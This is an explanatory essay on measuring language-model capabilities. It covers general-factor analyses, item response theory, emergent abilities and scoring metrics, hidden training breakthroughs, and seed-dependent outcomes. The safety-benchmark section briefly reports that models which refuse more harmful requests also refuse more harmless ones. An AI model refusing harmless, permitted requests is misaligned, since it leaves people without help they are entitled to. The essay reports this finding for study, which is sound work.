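Shares in real data are often about this large. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models that had only been pretrained, using eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. One general factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The pattern extends to economic benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) included them in a set of twelve and found strong positive correlations between almost all pairs.

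A general factor is most useful if it predicts results on new tasks. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks, using a formula fitted only to weaker models. But programming ability mattered most in that formula, so the result supports using a few numbers more than using one.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) also favoured a few factors in an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between 27 tasks across 29 models. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text, explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, and a total score would partly hide this trade-off. With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data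 poorly.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Simple averages are misleading when models have taken different tests. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items along with the ability of the test-takers. In its common two-parameter form, the pass probability is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. With a slope of 1, a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance of passing an item of difficulty 1 and a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty −1. If its ability rises to 1, those chances rise to 50% and 88%.

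The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, using the benchmark score instead of the pass probability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and gives a range of plausible values for each capability. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling give little information about ability. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

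The slopes determine how much a gain on the index raises the expected score on each benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, about 145. When a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks with only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained 81% of the variance on average. The paper also compared it with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The capability number explained 85% of the variance in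 the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The combined number thus predicted a separate measure better than most of its component benchmarks did, which is good evidence for the defenders.

### What remains after the general factor

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI examined what the general factor leaves out by running a PCA on the index's data, keeping only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component gave positive weight to every benchmark but captured only about half the variance, well below the 75% to 80% in the other studies, perhaps because the analysis left out older benchmarks and had to estimate missing scores.

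The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but it was easy to interpret. It gave positive weight to tests in which agents operate computers or do office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The Rosetta Stone data show a similar specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

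Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on each skill separately and improve them all at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but under the second explanation a correlation could weaken as soon as a developer neglected one skill. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

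Kearns (2026) offers another possible explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that separates size from ability, the dominant factor disappeared. This statistical model also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method based on principal components. A factor that mostly reflects size is of little help to someone choosing between two models of the same size.

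### Why one number works less well among similar models

The share of variance that a general factor explains depends on which models are compared. Suppose a model's benchmark score is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated specific skill, and that across all models the standard deviation is 20 points for general ability and 3 points for specific skill. The general factor then explains 20²/(20² + 3²), or 98%, of the variance. Among near-equal frontier models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 2 points while that of specific skill is still 3, and the share falls to 2²/(2² + 3²), or 31%.

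| | All models | Near-equal frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of general ability | 20 points | 2 points |
| Spread of specific skill | 3 points | 3 points |
| Variance explained by general ability | 98% | 31% |
| Chance that the model with more general ability scores higher on the benchmark | 95% | 69% |

The last row assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve. The specific skills are the same size in both columns, so the 98% means only that they are small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, not that they are negligible. That gap matters little to a buyer who has already ruled out the worst models.

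Epoch AI warns that its own correlations cover a wide range of models. Those with published time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the gap between Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 was 1.25 units.

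Narrower comparisons do usually show a weaker general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, but 77% after removing the general improvement over time. Within single periods of model development, its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64%, although the last figure comes from only four models. Sha and Zhao found a more extreme example in two leaderboard benchmarks, competition mathematics and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Scores on the two are positively correlated overall, but the correlation is −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

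The general factor doesn't always disappear, however. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between coding and science scores across 34 frontier models. Coding scores still leave about 48% of the variance in science scores unexplained.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals specialised abilities, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative after its removal, and all ten averaged −0.24. But removing the factor meant subtracting a nearly equal-weighted average of the five benchmarks, which forces each model's remainders to add up to about zero. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if the remainders are pure noise, so the negative average is not evidence of specialisation.

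Benchmarks can also rank models very differently even when one component explains most of the variance in scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity tests and found that one component explained 95% of the variance in accuracy. Yet when the same ten models rated the severity of software vulnerabilities on two benchmarks, roughly a third of the pairs of models ranked in a different order on each. Some of this difference probably came from the benchmarks' scoring rules rather than from the models.

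Most of these analyses also start from benchmark totals. They cannot detect churn on single items, gaps between groups of users or inconsistency between attempts, because the totals have already averaged these away.

### Items that move in opposite directions

In an IRT model with one ability, θ, and positive slopes, raising θ raises the pass probability on every item. The IRT model therefore cannot represent an update that makes an AI model better at some items and worse at others, as all the OpenAI updates in Xu and Wu's study did. Suppose an update raises the pass probability on one item from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 90% to 30%. If the two items have the same slope, the best fit gives both versions the same ability and predicts 60% on each item. A negative slope for the second item would fit this update, but it would also imply that every more capable model is less likely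 to pass that item.

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability and d reflects its difficulty. One ability can now rise while the other falls.

*BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) applies this approach to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The program had no information about which benchmarks were which, but it recovered two main abilities that matched general reasoning and safety. MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.97 with the reasoning ability. Scores on six of the safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, correlated with the safety ability at between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value.

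Two other safety benchmarks mostly measured reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety, so a low score may mean that a model misunderstood the questions. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and models score higher when they don't provide it. It correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, so a model that improves at reasoning will tend to gain on MMLU-Pro and lose on WMDP. An average of the two would hide much of the change.

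BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of answers to questions it had not seen a model attempt, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. Much of this gain may come from knowing which questions are hard, which would not require a second ability. The ordinary average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on unseen questions. Ai2 also notes that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different set of benchmarks could produce different abilities.

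Safety may not be a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance on eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of test were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). Averaging the two scores equally would give 50% to both a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing.

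### Reliable defaults and unique strengths

Averages also favour models that are decent on everything over models that are excellent on a few tasks. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this using results from TabArena, a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as customer records. The results covered 27 models on 51 datasets. The paper calls a model irreplaceable on a dataset if it has the lowest error and its lead over every other model is statistically significant. Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset.

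They then added imaginary models to the leaderboard. One that came sixth on every dataset ranked first overall by both average rank and Elo, a rating based on wins and losses against each other model. Another, which came either first or last on each dataset, missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures even when it was first on more than half of the datasets. Its last places worsen its average rank. If it is first on 60% of the datasets and last of 28 on the rest, its average rank is 11.8.

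Real models show the same contrast. RealMLP led the leaderboard when TabArena launched, but in the new analysis it was among the best on only two datasets and was never irreplaceable, partly because newer models have since been added. Its strength was that it rarely did badly. CatBoost fell well behind on many datasets but was the only model to reach the best performance on some others.

Irreplaceability is a fragile measure because adding a near-copy of a model can make both replaceable. The significance test also compares results from overlapping splits of the same data, so it may label too many differences as significant. Tschalzev and colleagues agree that averages work for choosing a reliable default, and they suggest starting with that default before trying models with unusual strengths. Any average rank favors consistent models, though the size of the effect may differ for language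 models.

### Stable, cheap and hard to cherry-pick

Defenders of a single score can accept all of this and still prefer it for most public comparisons. An average over thousands of items has a small margin of error, while the finer differences it hides are often too small for the available data to confirm. A single score also requires little computation or testing. Fitting the Rosetta Stone model to existing scores takes a few seconds, and in BenchMIRT a well-chosen 10% of the questions gave nearly the same picture of the models' abilities as the full set.

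A fixed index also limits selective reporting. If two equally good models are tested on 39 benchmarks, each will lead on about half of them, and its developer can advertise only those. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish all results, including those that make a developer's model look bad. However, developers can still train their models to do well on the benchmarks in the index.

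Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. It added 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index because the general index contains almost none on that subject. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than one would expect from its general score. A buyer can use the general index to rule out much weaker models, then compare the rest on a domain index or on the buyer's own tasks.

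## Smooth training curves and sudden learning

Developers also rely on averages during training, when they track summary measures such as the loss (the error that training reduces) and benchmark scores. They plot similar measures against model size to forecast what a larger model will be able to do. These curves can mislead because averaging over many skills can smooth out sudden gains in individual skills, and all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual learning look sudden.

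### How strict scoring creates a jump

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only for an exact match. If it gets each token right independently with probability p, its exact-match accuracy is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

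If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, exact-match accuracy rises from 11% to 60% when accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%. A model with 50% accuracy per token would usually score zero on a test of 100 such questions, even though it has already learned a good deal.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If abilities do emerge this way, a developer could train a model with a dangerous ability that its smaller predecessors showed no sign of.

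Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. The same model outputs can show a sharp jump under an all-or-nothing metric and steady improvement under a smoother one. When they scored addition problems digit by digit, larger models got steadily more digits right, as Quanta Magazine reported. They also proposed larger test sets, which can detect low success rates that a small test records as zero.

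Both ways of scoring are valid. Someone who wants to make a call can't use a telephone number with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for that person the jump is real. But a developer who wants to forecast the next model's performance will learn more from the accuracy per digit.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

A smoother metric has a drawback for forecasting, because it does not directly give the exact-match score that users care about. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore kept the strict metric and improved its resolution. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, and records the number of attempts, K. The estimated pass probability is

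PU = r/K

Hu and colleagues usually set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimate is 0.005%. An ordinary run of HumanEval, with one answer to each of its 164 problems, cannot produce a score between zero and 0.6%.

The estimates are rough when r is so small. They are also too high on average when success is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, they are too high by a factor of about nine with r = 1 and about two with r = 2. Small models succeed least often, so this bias probably makes their scores look closer to larger models' scores than they are.

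Hu and colleagues then derived the shape that the curve should have. Researchers already knew that the loss tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters, N. The probability of a correct answer is e raised to the power of minus the answer's total loss, so if that loss shrinks as c × N^(−α), then

PU = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Suppose each model in a series is large enough to have half the total loss of the previous one, so the loss falls from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The pass probability then rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, 8% and 29%. On an ordinary test, scores would stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly, although the loss halved every time. If the formula holds, plotting log(−log PU) against log N gives a straight line, which a developer can extend to larger models.

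To test this, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, on different data. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the largest model's score.

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
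| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction was almost exact, but the last was 19% too high. Emoji Movie, in which a model guesses a film from a row of emojis, is a standard example of an emergent ability, so even a rough forecast is informative. But the forecasts covered only a small increase in model size, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest.

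Five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples did not follow the formula. Scores on these tasks rose faster and faster compared with the straight line, a pattern Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They also proved that having many steps in a task would have the opposite effect, although some researchers had suggested that it explains emergent abilities. If every step follows the formula at its own rate, the easy steps speed up progress at first and the hardest one slows it down later.

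Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several circuits, or parts of the network that can each solve the task, and that a circuit which improves faster eventually overtakes the others. Curves based on two circuits fitted the data better than the original formula, but Hu and colleagues describe their check of this explanation as superficial. Each task also had only 20 questions. PassUntil works only where random guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests such as MMLU.

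### A threshold in the loss

Size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters, because it had trained on more and better-filtered text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore compared models by their pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size, although they may still diverge with further training.

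Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

Du and colleagues then checked whether strict scoring had caused the threshold. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the curves still stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve earlier, but it can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the correct option. On a four-option question, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. Assigning 25% to every option improves the score to 0.75.

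This is good evidence that strict scoring does not explain every threshold. But scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, rather than jumping. Du and colleagues also used the continuous measures only on the multiple-choice tests, so strict scoring could still explain the flat start on GSM8K, where the answer has to match exactly. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar link to loss in small models. Each ability appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes, except one, which appeared at a slightly higher loss in the smallest model.

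### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average can also stay flat because performance improves on some questions while it declines on others. Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They scored each answer by how close the probability of the correct option was to 1, and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty.

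On the hardest questions, models got worse with more training compute before they got better, which gives a U-shaped curve. On the easiest questions, they got better, then worse, and then steadily better. The early changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved. It began to rise at about the point where models started to improve again on the easy questions. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, some clearer than others, on five tasks from BIG-bench.

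One explanation for the early decline is that a model with partial ability favors wrong answers that look right. For example, an MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy".

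Wu and Lo grouped the questions by difficulty using the scores of the same below-threshold models that they then plotted, which weakens this result. Some gap between easy and hard questions would appear even if those models were guessing. One question in the easiest group asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models are unlikely to have known this, so questions may have been classed as easy partly because the models happened to favour the right option. Sorting the questions by the scores of half the models and plotting the scores of the other half would remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of habits that all the models share, such as a preference for one answer letter.

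Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast from models below the threshold. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two. The average predicted the rise on MMLU, while a single S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. However, they chose the type of curve for each group after seeing the pattern, so the method still needs testing on results that nobody has seen.

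### Why many sudden steps look smooth

Suppose a model learns many separate skills during training. The loss on each skill follows an S-shaped curve that stays high at first, falls quickly when the model learns the skill, and then stays low. The total loss at training step t is

L(t) = L_final + Σ a_i/(1 + e^((t − t_i)/w))

Here t_i is the step at which the model is halfway through learning skill i, a_i is how much that skill lowers the total, and w sets how long the fall takes.

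If a model learns only one skill, and learns it suddenly, its loss curve has an obvious drop. Suppose instead that it learns 100 equally important skills, each over about 100 training steps, at times spread evenly across 10,000 steps. The model is learning about one skill at any time, so every 100 steps bring about 1% of the total improvement and the curve looks almost like a straight line. A visible drop appears only if the model learns many skills at once or if one skill lowers the loss much more than the others.

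*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a similar case in language models. If a text contains A B C and later A B, a model can learn to predict C by looking back at the earlier passage. Researchers tracked this kind of learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The benefit of extra context grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as parts of the network called induction heads formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

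A model's treatment of different groups can also change while the usual scores barely move. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tracked Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, on sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person in one of two occupations. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became better and more confident at answering "male" than "female" when each was correct. A common measure of bias, which considers only the model's top choice, showed no noticeable change at that point. Stopping training then would have lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%, but cut the gap between the two answers from 0.73 to 0.05 on the paper's new measure. The paper studied one training run of this model, so the gap might open at a different time in another run, or not at all.

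### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Both of those measures require someone to choose a skill or bias in advance. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden learning without doing so. They followed the loss on each example separately. One example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, so they also split each example's loss by direction in weight space.

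A model with nine million weights (parameters) corresponds to a point in a nine-million-dimensional space, and training moves this point. Any movement is a combination of movements along separate directions, just as a diagonal walk combines a distance north with a distance east. The method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has three steps.

1. Choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the slope of the loss changes most sharply, among those at right angles to all the directions already chosen. Discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since these mostly reflect swings back and forth.
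2. For each example x and direction b, calculate how much the movement along b changed the loss between one checkpoint and the next:

   POLCA(x, b) = ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩ + h

Here θ_t is the weights at checkpoint t, and ∇L is the slope of the loss on x. The angle brackets pick out the part along b, so the formula multiplies the slope along b by the distance moved along b. The last term, h, corrects for the change in slope along the way and is usually small.
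3. Add up these changes over time to give each example one loss curve per direction. For each direction, group examples with similarly shaped curves, leaving out those whose loss rose along that direction.

An example's ordinary loss curve can look almost flat while two larger changes partly cancel. Suppose the weights move 0.010 along one direction, where the example's loss has a slope of −2, and 0.015 along another, where the slope is +1. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.020 and the second raises it by 0.015, so the loss falls by only 0.005.

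Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a network with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched digit position, such as tens or hundreds, and did not separate digits that needed a carried 1 from digits that did not. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, about the share expected by chance. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. An older method, which splits the loss by individual weights instead of directions, reached 79%.

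POLCA had more chances to find a good group because it searched up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss has only one set of curves. But the older method also searched 50 weights, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. Even random directions produced a group with 90% carries, which suggests that splitting the loss matters more for finding the skill than choosing the best directions.

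The evidence that the learning was sudden is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened out, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they define a breakthrough as the point where an example's curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The figure therefore shows that some learning sped up late, but not how abruptly. It also depends heavily on the directions used, falling to 3.1% with random ones.

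They then applied POLCA to a network with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another case, the loss fell on one group of noun phrases while it rose on a similar group. The researchers refined the descriptions by hand and, unlike in the addition test, had no known list of skills to compare the groups with.

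### Grokking

Performance can also improve suddenly while the mechanism behind it grows gradually. The best-known example is grokking, which researchers described in 2022 after training small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks soon got all the training problems right, but their accuracy on new problems stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply.

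In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out that such a network solves the problems using trigonometric identities. They used this finding to build progress measures, which are calculated from the network's internal workings and track how far the solution has developed. As Barez and colleagues explain, these measures rose steadily during the long period when test accuracy was flat. Accuracy jumped when the general solution took over from memorised answers and the network then shed the parts that had stored them. But Nanda and colleagues could define the measures only after studying the finished network, so they did not predict the jump.

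### When luck decides which runs succeed

Most scaling curves contain one trained model per size. A model of the same size trained from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) might have performed differently. Suppose every run either learns a skill and scores 90%, or fails and scores zero, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
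| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average over many runs | 9% | 27% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
| One possible set of single runs | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last row looks like an ability that emerges at size 3, but the jump could come at size 2 or 4 in another set of runs. The 45% average at size 3 is also misleading, because no individual model scores close to that.

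In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in small networks trained on counting and addition. They trained 250 copies of each size for counting and 200 for addition, and tested them on longer sequences than any in training. At many sizes, the results clustered into successes and failures. As size increased, performance jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose steadily for others. On addition, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the chance of success and the average score of the successful runs mostly rose gradually.

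Two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each sequence, so strict scoring did not create the clusters. They did find one abrupt change as network size increased. Successful runs also first appeared at three layers, although most runs of that size still failed. Someone who trained only one copy per size would probably overestimate the network size the task requires.

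Chance can also produce a U-shaped curve. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell as networks became wider and then rose. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, wider networks did better throughout, so the average dipped because a smaller share of runs reached that level.

Two training runs can learn different rules from the same data, as a grammar task shows. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a network should move the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". All the example questions in training fitted both rules. In one set of 80 six-layer networks, most followed the correct rule every time on new sentences, but some never did.

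Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they took the finished model with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They made 80 copies this way and trained each one further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mix, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At a 10% share, one cluster of copies stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share exceeded 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above that level. The 1.5-billion-parameter version already did so at a 10% share. Zhao and colleagues also measured the smaller model's loss on MMLU at that share. The results again formed distinct clusters, and a statistical test rejected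 a single cluster (p < 0.001). The model's ordinary training loss, however, formed one smooth cluster, so a developer watching only that curve would not have known which copies had failed.

The Qwen clusters differed mostly in answer format. Copies that scored near zero failed to give a valid answer letter, while many in the higher cluster did little better than guessing. All 80 copies kept most of their original training. The experiment therefore shows that whether a model relearns how to answer multiple-choice questions can depend on chance, but it does not show the same for acquiring the underlying knowledge in a new training run.

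### How far the findings reach

Strict scoring explains some emergent abilities but not all of them. Schaeffer's comment to Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric therefore goes too far. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team itself found that 8% of the BIG-bench datasets with the sharpest jumps remained emergent. Barez and colleagues agree that sharp changes also occur under continuous measures. They consider it an open question which jumps in performance reflect real changes inside a model. (One of the survey's authors, Naomi Saphra, also worked on POLCA and the study of seeds.)

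It is much less clear how often sudden learning or two-cluster outcomes occur in the largest models. The controlled evidence comes from networks with a few million parameters and from partly reset copies of Qwen2.5. Luck may also matter less in larger models, as it did in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

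Forecasts of new abilities are improving, but only over small increases in training compute. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will be able to do it. Nearly all the evidence that internal measurements give early warning of a sudden change comes from researchers who already knew when the change had happened.

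A smooth loss curve or a score of zero therefore gives developers little assurance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a program can check the answers, sampling thousands of attempts per task can reveal the ability while the model still shows it only rarely. Where the outcomes of training runs fall into two clusters, one failed run is also weak evidence that the next will fail, because the same recipe with a different seed may succeed.

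## Models that score the same and respond differently to new data or training

The copies of Qwen2.5 that failed to relearn multiple-choice questions had visibly lower scores than the others. But in other experiments, all the copies do equally well on the standard test, and differences appear only on new kinds of data or after further training. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the same test. A developer then can't use the test score to choose between them, and which one they get depends on chance details such as the random seed.

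*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten equally common kinds of image. A model with 94% accuracy could score 94% on every kind, or 100% on nine kinds and 40% on the tenth. A breakdown by kind would reveal this difference. Underspecification can be harder to detect, because models may score the same on every part of the test and differ only on data the test does not contain.

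### Copies that differ on unfamiliar data

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

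McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model that accepts any sentence made from the same words will get these wrong. The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would have given 50%. Comparing their answers item by item on the standard test would have revealed little of this difference, since any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the copies that did relatively well on such pairs and the copies that failed in two separate low-loss regions of weight space. Other researchers found similar two-cluster outcomes across seeds.

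*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed the same problem in image recognition, medicine and language. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not detectably predict its score on altered ones. A larger classifier with much more pretraining was more accurate on altered images, but its copies still varied more on some of them than on ordinary photographs.

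Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the training data lead every model to make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Every copy trained on those images would probably learn to use the ink, so testing one copy would reveal the fault in all of them. When the training process is underspecified, a good result for one copy is only weak evidence that the next will do well, so a developer who retrains a model has to repeat the tests on unfamiliar data.

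The medical results are less clear. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Among ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more between copies than chance would explain for one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). But four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

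Forde and colleagues trained 50 copies of a chest X-ray model that differed only in the order of the training images. For each condition, the copies' overall scores (AUCs) differed by at most 0.023. The gap between men and women in the share of cases detected varied much more, by up to 23 percentage points for one condition. Some of this variation may be chance, because the study included conditions with only slightly more than 50 test images per sex, where one image can change the share detected by up to 2 percentage points.

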